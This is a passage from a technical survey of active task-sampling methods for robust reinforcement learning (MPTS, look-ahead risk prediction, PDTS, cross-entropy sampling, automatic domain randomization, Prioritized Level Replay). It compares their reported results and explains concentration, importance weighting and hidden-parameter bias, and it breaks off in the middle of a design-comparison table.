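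These figures are for an exhaustive method that runs only twice as many environments as it trains on. To select the worst 10%, it would have to run ten times as many as it trains on. If each extra batch adds 35% of the original running time, training would take about four times as long as with uniform sampling. MPTS would only have to score more candidates, which is far quicker than simulating them.

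### An old description of a new policy

MPTS trains its model on runs from the old policy, θₜ, then uses that model to choose data for the new policy, θₜ₊₁. Wen and colleagues argue that this lag can make the model rank environments in the wrong order, even when it fits the old runs perfectly.

Suppose a walking robot has an expected return of 1,000 at a torso mass of 8.5 and 1,500 at a mass of 3.5. The latest batch contains mostly heavy robots, and the update raises the return at 8.5 to 1,900 but lowers it at 3.5 to 1,300. Light robots are now harder, but a model trained on the latest batch to predict difficulty will still rate heavy ones as harder. This error will last at least until the next batch is complete, and longer if that batch includes no light robots.

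Wen and colleagues prove a bound on the prediction error. With high probability, the average difference over the source distribution between the predicted difficulty ŷₜ and the new policy's actual difficulty yₜ₊₁ satisfies

E|ŷₜ(p) − yₜ₊₁(p)| ≤ √(A + S) + L·h·G

- A is the smallest squared error that this type of model could achieve for the old policy.
- S is the additional squared error from having only one batch of pairs to learn from.
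- L·h·G is the error due to the lag. The update moves the policy's weights by at most hG, and L is the greatest change in difficulty per unit of that movement.

Running more environments per batch reduces S but leaves L·h·G unchanged. A lower learning rate reduces the lag error but slows training.

The bound is too loose to predict the size of the error in practice. One part of S is 2R²√(log(2/δ)/(2B)), where R is the full range of possible difficulties, B is the batch size and δ is now the probability that the bound fails. For B = 20 and δ = 0.05, this part alone makes the bound at least 78% of R. The proof also assumes that the pairs are a random sample from the source distribution, but MPTS selects many of them. Wen and colleagues call the decomposition diagnostic.

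### Predicting one update ahead

Their remedy is the in-context risk predictive model (ICRPM), which predicts difficulty after the next update. It takes the latest batch of pairs, Hₜ, and a candidate p, and predicts yₜ₊₁(p) with an error bar.

The training examples come from consecutive batches that the policy has already run. For example, after iteration 8, the model receives all the pairs of environment parameters and difficulties from iteration 7, along with one parameter from iteration 8, and learns to predict the difficulty recorded for that parameter. To choose the batch for iteration 9, it receives the pairs from iteration 8 and a new candidate parameter, and predicts the candidate's difficulty. Training and prediction take no additional simulator runs.

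Training minimizes

−Σₖ cᵏ · (1/B) Σᵢ log P(yₜ₋ₖ₊₁,ᵢ | pₜ₋ₖ₊₁,ᵢ, Hₜ₋ₖ), for k = 1 to W

With W = 3 and c = 0.9, the model learns from the last three transitions between batches, with weights of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Reusing older transitions gives it more examples, and the falling weights reduce the influence of outdated ones.

The pairs in Hₜ record which environments the policy has just trained in and how it performed, so the model can learn how updates tend to change the profile. In the example above, it might learn that after a batch of mostly heavy robots, the policy gets better with heavy robots and slightly worse with light ones. The default network is a transformer, which compares the candidate with each pair in the latest batch.

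For this model, Wen and colleagues replace the bound with

E|ŷₜ₊₁(p) − yₜ₊₁(p)| ≤ e + (b/2)·h²·G²

where b limits how quickly the gradient of the difficulty changes, and e is the model's error in predicting the new difficulty to a first approximation. Halving the learning rate halves the lag error in MPTS but divides the h² term here by four. The improvement depends on e being small, which the proof assumes instead of establishing. They expect the model to be less reliable when updates are abrupt, rewards are very noisy, or recent batches contain few environments like the candidate.

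### Results on five tasks

Wen and colleagues compared the methods on five of the tasks, again with ten runs each. The table gives the average return in the worst 10% of environments, with standard errors. Higher returns are better.

| Method | HalfCheetahVel | Walker2dVel | ReacherPos | Lunar-Lander | Ergo-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (ERM) | −209.9 ± 7.6 | −34.2 ± 20.7 | −31.1 ± 5.4 | 185.5 ± 30.4 | 70.1 ± 1.4 |
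| Exhaustive (DRM) | −195.5 ± 8.4 | −26.0 ± 14.7 | **−26.5 ± 5.6** | 96.8 ± 36.6 | 72.9 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting (GDRM) | −206.4 ± 8.0 | −42.8 ± 16.6 | −30.7 ± 6.1 | 93.7 ± 38.0 | 70.2 ± 1.7 |
| Stored hard environments (OHTM) | −194.8 ± 10.3 | −40.8 ± 21.3 | −28.9 ± 5.6 | 215.7 ± 17.9 | 72.6 ± 2.0 |
| MPTS | −184.0 ± 8.3 | −27.9 ± 19.1 | −33.2 ± 8.0 | 251.8 ± 4.1 | 75.7 ± 1.1 |
| Look-ahead (ICRPM) | **−180.2 ± 6.4** | **−1.5 ± 7.2** | −27.8 ± 3.8 | **265.8 ± 2.1** | **78.3 ± 0.7** |

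MPTS beats uniform sampling by more than two standard errors of the difference on HalfCheetahVel, Lunar-Lander and Ergo-Reacher. On Walker2dVel, its lead is far smaller than the standard error. On ReacherPos, it scores slightly below uniform sampling and lowest of all six methods, although the standard errors are large enough that this could be chance. These results are weaker than those of Wang and colleagues, who reported gains of more than 20% on every Meta-RL task. The gain on HalfCheetahVel here, for example, is 12%.

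Exhaustive selection got the best result on ReacherPos. If the differences there are real, training on hard environments helps, and MPTS probably failed because it mispredicted which environments were hard. The look-ahead model scored close to exhaustive selection, which fits this explanation.

The pattern reversed on Lunar-Lander, where exhaustive selection scored 96.8 and uniform sampling scored 185.5. Exhaustive selection also did worse in the worst half of environments (184.2 compared with 243.0). Wang and colleagues attribute this to unsolvable environments, which worst-case selection keeps choosing. MPTS may have avoided the problem partly because it includes random environments, since OHTM also fills half its batch at random and beat uniform sampling without predicting anything. Neither paper tests exhaustive selection with a random half, which would have checked this explanation.

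The look-ahead model scored higher than MPTS on all five tasks. The difference is about three standard errors on Lunar-Lander and two on Ergo-Reacher, but on the Meta-RL tasks it could be due to chance. The look-ahead model's predictions ranked environments more accurately throughout training. Its running time on Walker2dVel was almost the same, at 1.08 times that of uniform sampling.

The selection rule may explain some of the difference. The look-ahead sampler draws 1.5 times as many candidates as it needs and keeps those with the highest predicted difficulty, without a bonus for uncertainty. For a batch of 20, it draws 30 candidates and discards the 10 with the lowest predicted difficulty, so it too trains on far more than the worst 10%.

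Wen and colleagues ran further tests on Lunar-Lander to find out what caused the improvement. Their method still outperformed MPTS when they replaced the transformer with a simpler network of the same size. MPTS also still did worse when given the same three batches of history, with the same weights. This suggests that predicting ahead matters more than the type of network or the extra data, at least on this task. They chose the three-batch window because it gave the best tail performance on Lunar-Lander, so it is worth retuning for a task where the policy changes faster or slower.

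## Choosing the training batch from the predictions

A risk predictive model gives every candidate in the pool a predicted difficulty μ(p) and an error bar σ(p). The sampler still has to turn those numbers into a batch of B environments. There are three common acquisition rules:

- Highest predicted difficulty: keep the B candidates with the highest μ(p). Wen and colleagues use this rule.
- Upper confidence bound: keep the B candidates with the highest μ(p) + κσ(p), where κ sets the bonus for uncertainty. Wang and colleagues use this rule in MPTS.
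- Posterior sampling: draw one plausible difficulty curve from the model and keep the B candidates that are highest on it. This is Thompson sampling applied to a whole batch.

In this invented example, a robot arm carries a payload of up to 10 kg. A payload's difficulty is the distance in centimetres by which the arm misses a target. The pool contains six payloads, and the batch has room for two. Bold marks the payloads each rule selects.

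| Payload (kg) | Predicted difficulty μ | Error bar σ | μ + 3σ | First posterior draw | Second posterior draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 9 | **41** | 17 | **27** |
| 2.0 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 4.0 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| 6.5 | 15 | 4 | 27 | 16 | 13 |
| 8.8 | **24** | 2 | 30 | **25** | 23 |
| 9.3 | **26** | 2 | **32** | **24** | **26** |

Selecting by μ takes the two heaviest payloads, so it collects no data on very light ones, where the model's predictions are very uncertain. The upper confidence bound at κ = 3 replaces the 8.8 kg payload with the 0.5 kg one. Below about κ = 1.4, the rule makes the same choice as μ alone. Above 5.5, it takes the 0.5 and 6.5 kg payloads, leaving out both payloads that are predicted to be hard with high confidence.

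Posterior sampling has no κ to tune. If the draws were normal and independent across payloads, it would select the two heaviest about 83% of the time and include the 0.5 kg payload about 15% of the time. It also takes less computation, because the model makes one prediction per candidate instead of the several needed to estimate σ.

### Why a larger pool can make training worse

Scoring a candidate takes almost no time, so the pool can be very large, but a larger pool makes the selection more extreme. With a batch of 20, selecting from a pool of 30 keeps the hardest two thirds of the candidates, selecting from 160 keeps the hardest eighth, and selecting from 1,280 keeps the hardest 1/64. If payloads are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 kg and heavier ones are always harder, those batches cover roughly 3.3 to 10 kg, 8.75 to 10 kg and 9.84 to 10 kg.

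Qu and colleagues call this the concentration issue. They prove that if difficulty has a single peak, the probability that the whole batch lies within any fixed margin of the maximum difficulty approaches 1 as the pool grows. In their test on Walker2dVel, MPTS's performance collapsed when the pool was eight times the batch size. The sampled target speeds were concentrated in a narrow range.

Wang and colleagues found a similar limit on a toy problem, in which a network sees ten points from a sine wave of unknown amplitude and phase and has to predict the rest. They tried pools of one, two, four and eight times the batch size. Larger pools reduced the average error at first, but eight times the batch size was too large, and they recommend a moderate pool.

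Training on the hardest eighth isn't harmful in itself, since EffAcTS trained good policies on roughly the hardest tenth. That may have worked because its probes kept supplying data from outside the batch. But once an MPTS batch has narrowed, the model gets no data from the rest of the range, so its predictions can miss a drop in performance there.

Concentration is worse with few environment parameters. If the hardest 1/64 of the parameter space is a cube in one corner, it spans 1.6% of each parameter's range with one parameter, 12.5% with two, and 59% with eight. The pool sizes for MPTS fit this pattern, growing from 2.5 times the batch for Lunar-Lander (one parameter) to 5 times for Pusher, in which an arm pushes a puck (two parameters), and 25 times for Ergo-Reacher (eight parameters).

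An uncertainty bonus doesn't reliably prevent concentration, because neighbouring candidates tend to have similar means and error bars, and therefore similar scores. Updating the error bars after each choice, as Gotovos and colleagues did for their batches of measurements, could help here.

The bonus can still be useful. Wang and colleagues compared κ = 1, 3, 6 and 9 on the sine problem and found that larger values gave lower average errors. Selecting by uncertainty alone did worse, so they always keep predicted difficulty in the score. The best κ for the average may not be the best for the worst environments, so it makes sense to tune κ on tail returns when those environments matter most.

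### Adding a reward for diversity

Qu and colleagues designed Posterior and Diversity Synergized Task Sampling (PDTS) to make large pools usable. It keeps the risk predictive model from MPTS and changes the selection:

1. Draw a pool of 64 times the batch size from the source distribution.
2. Draw one summary z from the model and use it to predict a difficulty d(p) for every candidate.
3. Find the batch with the highest total of Σᵢ d(pᵢ) + w Σᵢⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖².
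4. Run the policy in those environments, update it, and retrain the model on the results.

The second sum in step 3 covers all pairs in the batch and is larger when the environments are farther apart. Its weight is w. In the first posterior draw above, the payloads of 8.8 and 9.3 kg have a total difficulty of 49. With payloads divided by 10 and w = 20, their distance adds only 0.05. The payloads of 0.5 and 9.3 kg have a total difficulty of 41, but their distance adds 15.5, so the method selects this pair.

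A pool of 1,280 environments contains about 5 × 10⁴³ possible batches of 20, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so Qu and colleagues use simple approximate algorithms. A greedy search, for example, repeatedly adds the environment that raises the total most. It evaluates the formula about 25,000 times, which is still far quicker than simulation.

Squared distance rewards extremes more than even coverage, which matters when there are few parameters. On a range from 0 to 1, four evenly spaced environments have a total squared distance of 2.2, while two at each end have a total of 4. A large w can therefore split the batch between opposite ends of the range and leave the middle empty. Rewarding each environment's distance to its nearest neighbour would avoid this. The number of pairs grows faster than the batch size B, so doubling B roughly doubles the influence of diversity unless the builder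 lowers w.

### The bandit interpretation

The theory behind PDTS treats batch selection as a bandit problem. Each batch is an arm, and the reward for choosing it is the improvement in CVaR after training on it. The supply of arms is unlimited because new candidates arrive in every iteration. In this framework, MPTS corresponds approximately to an upper-confidence-bound strategy, and PDTS to posterior sampling with an added term for diversity.

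The match is only approximate because MPTS adds up the error bars of individual environments. If 20 predictions have independent errors of size σ, their total has an error of √20 × σ, or about 4.5σ, but MPTS uses 20σ. MPTS therefore gives uncertainty more weight than the bandit rule would with the same κ.

Qu and colleagues also argue that the batch with the highest difficulties gives the largest improvement in CVaR from one small update. Their argument assumes that every batch produces a gradient of the same size, which fails for impossible environments, where the gradient may be zero. The argument also covers only one update, so it doesn't show that always choosing the hardest batch leads to the best final policy.

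A larger pool also makes impossible environments a bigger problem. If they make up 2% of the source distribution, a pool of 1,280 contains about 26 of them, enough to fill a batch of 20.

### How well PDTS works

Qu and colleagues ran each method seven times. On three of the four Meta-RL tasks, PDTS did more than 15% better than every other method in the worst 10% of environments. In domain randomization, it beat uniform sampling by more than 8% on all three physical control tasks, and by 73% on Lunar-Lander. PDTS also needed fewer training steps to match uniform sampling's best average return, by a factor of 2.4 on Pusher and 1.3 on Lunar-Lander.

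The advantage over MPTS is less certain. With PEARL as the learning algorithm, these were the average returns in the worst 5% of environments:

| Task | PDTS | MPTS | RoML | PEARL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahBody | 993 ± 26 | 945 ± 26 | 855 ± 35 | 847 ± 42 |
| HalfCheetahMass | 1,296 ± 41 | 1,209 ± 45 | 1,197 ± 59 | 1,118 ± 51 |

PDTS outperforms PEARL on its own by about three standard errors of the difference, but it outperforms MPTS by only about 1.3 or 1.4 standard errors, which could be chance. The practical benefit may be that PDTS is easier to tune, since it used a pool 64 times the batch size on every control task, while MPTS needed different pool sizes for different tasks.

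The ablations used the sine problem to save computation. Performance dropped sharply without the diversity term (w = 0). This is expected, because each posterior draw gives a single curve, whose highest points are usually close together. Values of w between 1 and 2 worked well, and much larger ones did worse. Adding either posterior sampling or the diversity term improved MPTS. As the pool grew, MPTS failed badly while PDTS kept improving.

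The quality of the predictions matters too. Qu and colleagues tried four versions of the model on Walker2dVel:

| Method | Return in worst 10% | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | −69.8 ± 7.6 | 38.9 ± 4.7 |
| PDTS, standard model | −22.4 ± 3.1 | 40.4 ± 3.1 |
| PDTS, deeper model | −30.5 ± 7.1 | 44.4 ± 3.7 |
| PDTS, shallower model | −41.2 ± 4.7 | 33.6 ± 4.0 |
| PDTS, plain network without encoder and decoder | −41.1 ± 4.9 | 33.0 ± 4.6 |

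With either of the two weakest models, PDTS lost about 40% of its gain in the tail, and its average return fell below that of uniform sampling.

### Is the rule or the predictor more important?

Wen and colleagues tested this on Lunar-Lander, with ten runs per method. They combined their look-ahead predictor with two acquisition rules, one that selects the highest predicted difficulties and one that adds a diversity bonus. Both versions beat PDTS, which uses the older predictor. Wen and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from the predictor.

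That conclusion is reasonable for small pools. The standard sampler keeps two thirds of its candidates, so no rule can concentrate its selections much. In a large pool, a better predictor might make concentration worse, because it would make fewer of the errors that scatter the selected environments. The experiment also covers only one task with one parameter. A small pool with the simplest rule is a sensible first version, and improving the predictor should come before trying more complex rules.

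### Mixing in random environments

The simplest safeguard is to fill part of each batch at random, as MPTS does with half of its batch. In a batch of 20, the ten random environments have about a 35% chance of including none from a region that makes up 10% of the distribution. Over three consecutive batches, that chance falls to about 4%, so the policy keeps training in every sizeable region.

Qu and colleagues found that mixing random environments into the batch reduces the damage from concentration but doesn't remove it, since performance still degrades as the pool grows. The selected half of the batch can still cluster, and those environments still strongly influence each update. Mixing also weakens the focus on hard environments. It works best with a moderately sized pool, and the random share is worth tuning.

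### Detecting concentration

The spread of the selected parameters is the first thing to check. In the payload example, the standard deviation is 2.9 kg for the source distribution and about 0.36 kg for a batch confined to the heaviest eighth. A histogram over the last few dozen batches also shows the spread, along with any clusters at opposite ends of the range, which the standard deviation would miss. A narrow spread may not be a problem, because the hard environments may really be that similar.

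A fall in prediction accuracy is a second warning sign. Wen and colleagues measure accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(N(N² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between an environment's predicted and actual rank among N environments. This measure ignores errors that don't affect the order. The random part of the batch gives the fairer test, as with the correlations reported for MPTS. With ten environments, chance alone moves the correlation by about 0.33, so it needs averaging over 20 or more iterations.

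The most direct way to detect overfitting to the selected region is to test the policy on a separate set of environments drawn from the source distribution. The policy is overfitting if returns rise in the selected environments while the worst returns in the separate set fall. Qu and colleagues validate their Meta-RL policies on 40 such environments at fixed intervals. With a batch of 20, one run in each of 40 environments every 20 iterations adds 10% to the number of runs. If this test shows overfitting, the easiest remedy is to shrink the pool to about twice the batch size.

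## Learning the sampling distribution directly

EffAcTS, MPTS and PDTS choose environments by predicting how the policy will perform in each candidate. A sampler can instead adjust the distribution it draws from, without making these predictions, so that it draws useful environments more often. Below, D₀(p) is the source distribution and D(p) is the sampler's current distribution. Passive sampling keeps D equal to D₀ throughout training.

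### Active Domain Randomization

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, first checked whether some environments are worth more than others. In Lunar-Lander, they varied the main engine strength from 8 to 20, where weaker engines make landing harder. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the full range than a policy trained on all of it. They had picked that narrow range by hand, and their method tries to find such ranges automatically. It trains a group of samplers by reinforcement learning alongside the policy:

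1. Each sampler, a small neural network, changes its current environment parameters by up to 5% of their range and proposes the result.
2. The policy runs once in each proposed environment and equally often in a reference environment with default parameters.
3. Another network, the discriminator, looks at the transitions in a run (state, action, next state) and estimates the probability C that the run came from a proposed environment.
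4. The sampler that proposed the environment gets the reward log C, which is highest when the discriminator recognizes the run easily.
5. The policy trains on the runs in the proposed environments, and the samplers and the discriminator update too.

There were 10 samplers for Lunar-Lander and 15 for the other tasks. Their update rule pushes similar samplers apart, so they don't all settle on the same environments.

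The discriminator replaces the return as a measure of difficulty. This helps when returns aren't comparable between environments, but a policy may behave unusually and still do well, as when a heavy robot walks with a different gait. The discriminator also takes the next state as input, so it could learn to recognize a weak engine from the lower thrust even when the policy lands well. Mehta and colleagues expect the reward to fall as the policy improves, and their Lunar-Lander run fits this. The samplers covered the range of engine strengths almost evenly for the first 650,000 steps, concentrated on strong engines until about 800,000, and moved to weak engines once the policy had mastered the strong ones.

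The final policy was nearly as good as the one trained on the hand-picked range, while the policy trained with uniform sampling failed on weak engines. In a task where an arm pushes a puck, the test regions were outside the training range, and the active method did best in all but one. On two real robot arms, five policies per method each attempted 25 random goals in every setting. The active policies did at least as well as the uniform ones, and their results varied less.

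However, training ended after a million steps in the proposed environments, not counting steps in the reference runs. If both kinds of run are equally long, the method simulates about two million steps in total, so a fair comparison would give uniform sampling the same number.

Impossible environments cause the same problem here as for low-return samplers. When the range of engine strengths started at 6, the samplers concentrated on values below about 8, where the lander almost always hits the ground too fast, and the policy learned nothing useful. The later MPTS experiments used strengths from 4 to 20. If the other settings were the same, about a quarter of that range was nearly impossible, which supports Wang and colleagues' explanation of why exhaustive selection failed on this task.

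### Importance weights

A policy that trains on environments from D improves its average return over D, which may not be what the builder wants. Importance weights correct for the difference. For any quantity f(p), such as a return or a gradient,

Σ D₀(p) f(p) = Σ D(p) · w(p) · f(p), where w(p) = D₀(p)/D(p)

The two sides are equal because D(p) cancels. A sampler can therefore draw environments from D, multiply each result by w(p), and still get the average over D₀ in expectation. This works as long as D gives nonzero probability to every environment that D₀ includes.

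Suppose 90% of roads are dry and 10% are icy, and a car's return is 100 on a dry road and 20 on an icy one. The true average is 92. A sampler that draws icy roads half the time gets an unweighted average of 60. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for dry roads and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for icy ones, and the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 92.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. If the sampler draws icy roads 99% of the time, a dry road has a weight of 90. About 82% of batches of 20 contain no dry road and give an estimate of 2. Most of the others contain one dry road and give about 452. The estimates still average 92 over many batches, but no single batch comes close to that.

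The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted runs that would give an equally precise estimate, and for large batches it approaches the number of runs divided by the mean of w². For a batch of 20, that formula gives:

| Share of icy roads in D | Weight of a dry road | Weight of an icy road | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (same as D₀) | 1 | 1 | 20 |
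| 50% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.11 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 90 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Effective sample size can be misleading when computed from a single batch. If a batch contains 20 icy roads and no dry ones, all 20 weights are equal, so the effective sample size comes out as 20 even though the batch contains no information about dry roads.

For the average return, then, drawing more icy roads helps only if they cause much of the noise, as rare collisions did in the ALOQ experiments. For CVaR at ε = 0.1, however, the target consists only of icy roads, so a sampler that draws only icy roads matches it exactly and every run has the same weight. The runs still need different weights if the sampler favours some hard environments over others, as the EffAcTS probes did.

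One simple way to limit the weights is to clip them. With limits of 1/5 and 5, the sampler that draws 99% icy roads gives stable estimates, but they average about 9 instead of the correct 92. Another is to draw a fraction ν of each batch from D₀ and the rest from D, and compute all weights against the mixture νD₀ + (1 − ν)D, so that no weight can exceed 1/ν. With ν = 0.2, the weight of a dry road falls from 90 to 4.8, and the estimate is still correct on average.

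### Refitting the distribution to the worst runs

The cross-entropy method moves D towards the environments with the worst recent outcomes. The builder chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters φ, such as normal distributions with a variable mean and variance. In 2022, Greenberg and colleagues combined the cross-entropy method with a gradually falling ε in an algorithm called CeSoR. With their usual settings, one iteration goes as follows.

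1. Draw 80 environments from D₀ and 320 from D, and run the policy in all 400.
2. Estimate the ε-quantile of the returns from the 80 runs in source environments.
3. Set a threshold at this quantile or at the 20th percentile of the sampled returns, whichever is higher.
4. Choose the φ that maximizes Σ wᵢ log D_φ(pᵢ) over the runs at or below the threshold. For a normal distribution, this just means computing their weighted mean and variance.
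5. Update the policy with a weighted CVaR gradient, clipping the weights to between 1/5 and 5.

The 20th percentile matters when ε is small. At ε = 0.01, the 80 source runs include on average fewer than one from the worst 1%, too few to fit a distribution. Fitting D to the worst fifth of each batch makes the next batch harder, so D approaches the tail in stages. In a test where the target was the lowest 10% of numbers between 0 and 1, the sample mean reached the target's mean of 0.05 within two iterations.

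The weights in step 4 keep the target fixed. Without them, environments to which D already assigns high probability would count more in the next fit simply because they had been sampled more often.

In one experiment, a car had to follow an erratic driver who braked hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost at ε = 0.01 by 28% compared with the baselines, and training with the usual filter did not produce reasonable driving. CeSoR sampled more sharp turns and emergency brakes, which brought the average return of its training runs close to the CVaR of the original environment.

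The same paper tested the two components separately in the guarded maze. Cross-entropy sampling with a fixed ε failed in the same way as the ordinary filter. Lowering ε gradually without the sampler produced a policy that took the risky short path. Only combining the two produced a policy that took the safe route, so an active sampler doesn't always remove the need for a warm-up.

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* applies the same sampler to policies that adapt to each environment. This version, RoML, uses weights when it refits D but not when it updates the policy. The policy update would need no weights if D matched the worst-ε subset exactly, but D only approximates that subset, so the policy trains on a somewhat different mixture of environments.

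Greenberg and colleagues compared RoML with its base algorithm 18 times, using 30 training runs each time. The average return in the worst 5% of tasks improved in all 18 comparisons, and the overall average improved in 5. Some gains were large, such as 1,072 to 1,259 on a Half-Cheetah with varying mass, while others were tiny, such as 1,365 to 1,368 on an Ant with a varying body. In three tests that varied ten randomly chosen simulator settings at once, the gains were 9%, 10% and 1% with VariBAD as the base algorithm. RoML trains on every run and needs no probes, so it uses no more simulation than the base algorithm.

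The main weakness is that the builder has to choose a suitable family of distributions. In the earlier Gaussian-process example, the worst 10% of robots were either lighter than 3.6 or heavier than 8.1. A normal distribution fitted to both groups has a mean of about 6.7 and a standard deviation of about 2.5. Even after discarding draws outside the limits of 3 and 9, only about 19% of its samples would be in the worst 10%, compared with 10% for passive sampling. A mixture of two normal distributions would do far better, but the builder has to know that two groups are possible.

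### Automatic domain randomization

All the samplers so far start from ranges chosen by the builder. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, which shares its initials with Active Domain Randomization, finds the ranges during training. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) starts with a single environment, using values measured on the real robot. Each parameter then gets its own range, which changes as follows.

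1. Pick one parameter at random and set it to the lower or upper end of its current range. Draw all the others from their ranges.
2. Run the policy and record the number of successes for that end of the range.
3. Once there are enough results for that end, average them and clear the record.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, widen the range by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, narrow it.

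In most runs, the method draws every parameter from its range. The runs at the edges also train the policy. But moving every edge takes many runs. With 8 parameters and 20 results per decision, the method needs 320 edge runs to decide once whether to move each of the 16 edges.

The method avoids the worst problem with impossible environments, because a parameter's range stops growing when the policy starts failing at the edge of that range. But it treats each parameter independently, and some physical parameters constrain each other. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), for example, static friction has to be at least as high as dynamic friction. The paper's sampler draws the dynamic value first, then draws the static value from the part of its range at or above the dynamic value, so that samples don't pile up at the boundary.

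Akkaya and colleagues compared their method with hand-chosen ranges on a task where a robot hand turns a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes, a dropped block or a timeout. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand:

| Policy | Training time | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy, original result | – | 43.4 ± 0.6 | 18.8 ± 5.4 |
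| Earlier policy, tested again | – | 33.8 ± 0.9 | 4.0 ± 1.7 |
| New policy, hand-chosen ranges | 13.8 days | 42.5 ± 0.7 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges | 13.8 days | 40.5 ± 0.7 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and larger run | – | 46.7 ± 0.5 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

With the same training time, automatic ranges gave about five times as many successes on the real robot hand as manually chosen ones. But OpenAI had tuned the manual ranges for an earlier version of the hardware and simulator, and even the old policy dropped from 18.8 successes to 4.0 on the new set-up. The experiment therefore shows that automatic ranges can work after a hardware change without retuning, but not that they beat ranges tuned for the current robot.

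In a second experiment, Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the gradual widening matters or only the final ranges. They trained policies from scratch with ranges fixed at four of the widths that the automatic method had reached. All of these policies learned more slowly than the one with growing ranges, and those with wider fixed ranges took longer. Widening the ranges gradually may therefore save training time even when the right ranges are already known.

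However, the method was not designed to save simulation, and training on the Rubik's cube used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. The method also has no fixed D₀, so there is no target distribution for importance weights to correct towards. The goal is a policy that copes with the widest possible ranges, and every environment within them counts equally.

### Prioritized Level Replay

Some simulators have no usable parameter vector. A game may generate each level from a random seed, and seeds 41 and 42 can produce completely different levels, so a predictive model can't learn anything from distances between seeds, and there is no parameter range to widen. *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) requires only that the simulator can recreate a level from its identifier.

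1. Decide at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one. Replays become more common as the policy sees more of the training levels.
2. For a replay, draw a level from the distribution (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C, which combines scores and staleness.
3. Run the policy, train on the result, and store the level's new score and the time of the run.

The score is (1/T) Σₜ |Aₜ|, the average size of the value network's error during the run. Errors should be small on levels that the policy always solves or always fails, because those outcomes are predictable, and large on levels at the limit of its ability. Later versions use regret or learnability instead. P_S is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1. P_C is proportional to the number of episodes since the policy last played the level.

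On the Procgen games, Jiang and colleagues used β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1. This β makes the exponent 10, so the highest-scoring level gets 99.9% of the probability in P_S. Replays of other levels then come mostly from the staleness term. This term also refreshes old scores, which reflect the policy as it was when it last played the level. PLR improved on uniform sampling only when both terms contributed (0 < ρ < 1).

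Agents trained with PLR on 200 levels of each of the 16 games had an average return on new levels that was 128% of that from uniform sampling. The gain was statistically significant in 10 games. Combined with a method that alters the images during training, PLR reached 176%, compared with 130% for the image method alone. On a set of grid mazes, PLR with 6,000 training levels beat uniform sampling from about 4 billion levels. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, and PLR needed no extra runs to score levels.

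*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that the original PLR lacks the equilibrium guarantee on regret described earlier, and shows how to add it. The modified version trains only on replayed levels and runs new levels only to score them.

PLR is still widely used. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies PLR's replay rule to generated levels of varying episode length, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses the rule to choose from its stored levels. PLR is less suitable when a few continuous parameters define the environments because, like the Atari bandit, it can't use one environment's score to predict another's.

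### When oversampling teaches the wrong behaviour

Sampling hard environments more often does no harm if the policy can infer which environment it is in. A policy with memory may detect a heavy torso after a few steps and adjust, however often heavy robots appeared in training. Problems arise when the parameter stays hidden. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of black ice. If ice is common in training, a car that can't see it may learn to drive slowly on every road.

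In another task, the agent has to choose between an apple and a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, while the banana gives 10 when it is correct. Always choosing the banana earns 3.0 on average, and always choosing the apple earns 2.1. If a sampler made the apple correct in 90% of training episodes, the apple would earn 2.7 and the banana only 1.0, so the policy would learn the wrong choice. PLR kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and it did worse than uniform sampling.

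The easiest remedy is to let the sampler choose only the visible parameters and draw the hidden ones from D₀. In the fruit task, PLR could then still select the number of rooms, and the policy learned to solve more complex layouts. But with this remedy, the sampler cannot add practice on ice. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR. At each step, it copies the car's physical state into a second simulator and redraws the hidden ice there according to D₀ and what the car has experienced so far. The policy trains on the reward and next state from the second simulator, so it can visit icy tracks often while learning from outcomes with realistic probabilities.

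They trained on tracks with about 6% ice on average and tested on longer Formula 1 tracks. These are mean returns over ten training runs, with standard errors:

| Ice on the test tracks | Uniform sampling | PLR | PLR, ice drawn from D₀ | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as D₀ | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
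| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |

PLR selected too little ice, the opposite of the failure in the driving example, because returns and therefore regret were higher on ice-free tracks. SAMPLR did much better on very icy tracks without losing performance on ordinary ones. It needs a simulator that can restart from any state, and running a second copy roughly doubles the simulation per step, a serious drawback when the simulator is slow.

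### Choosing a design

The methods differ in what they need and in the objective they end up training for:

| Method | What it needs | What the policy trains for | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Domain Randomization | Solvable ranges and a reference environment | Average over D, uncorrected | Several parameters, returns hard to compare |
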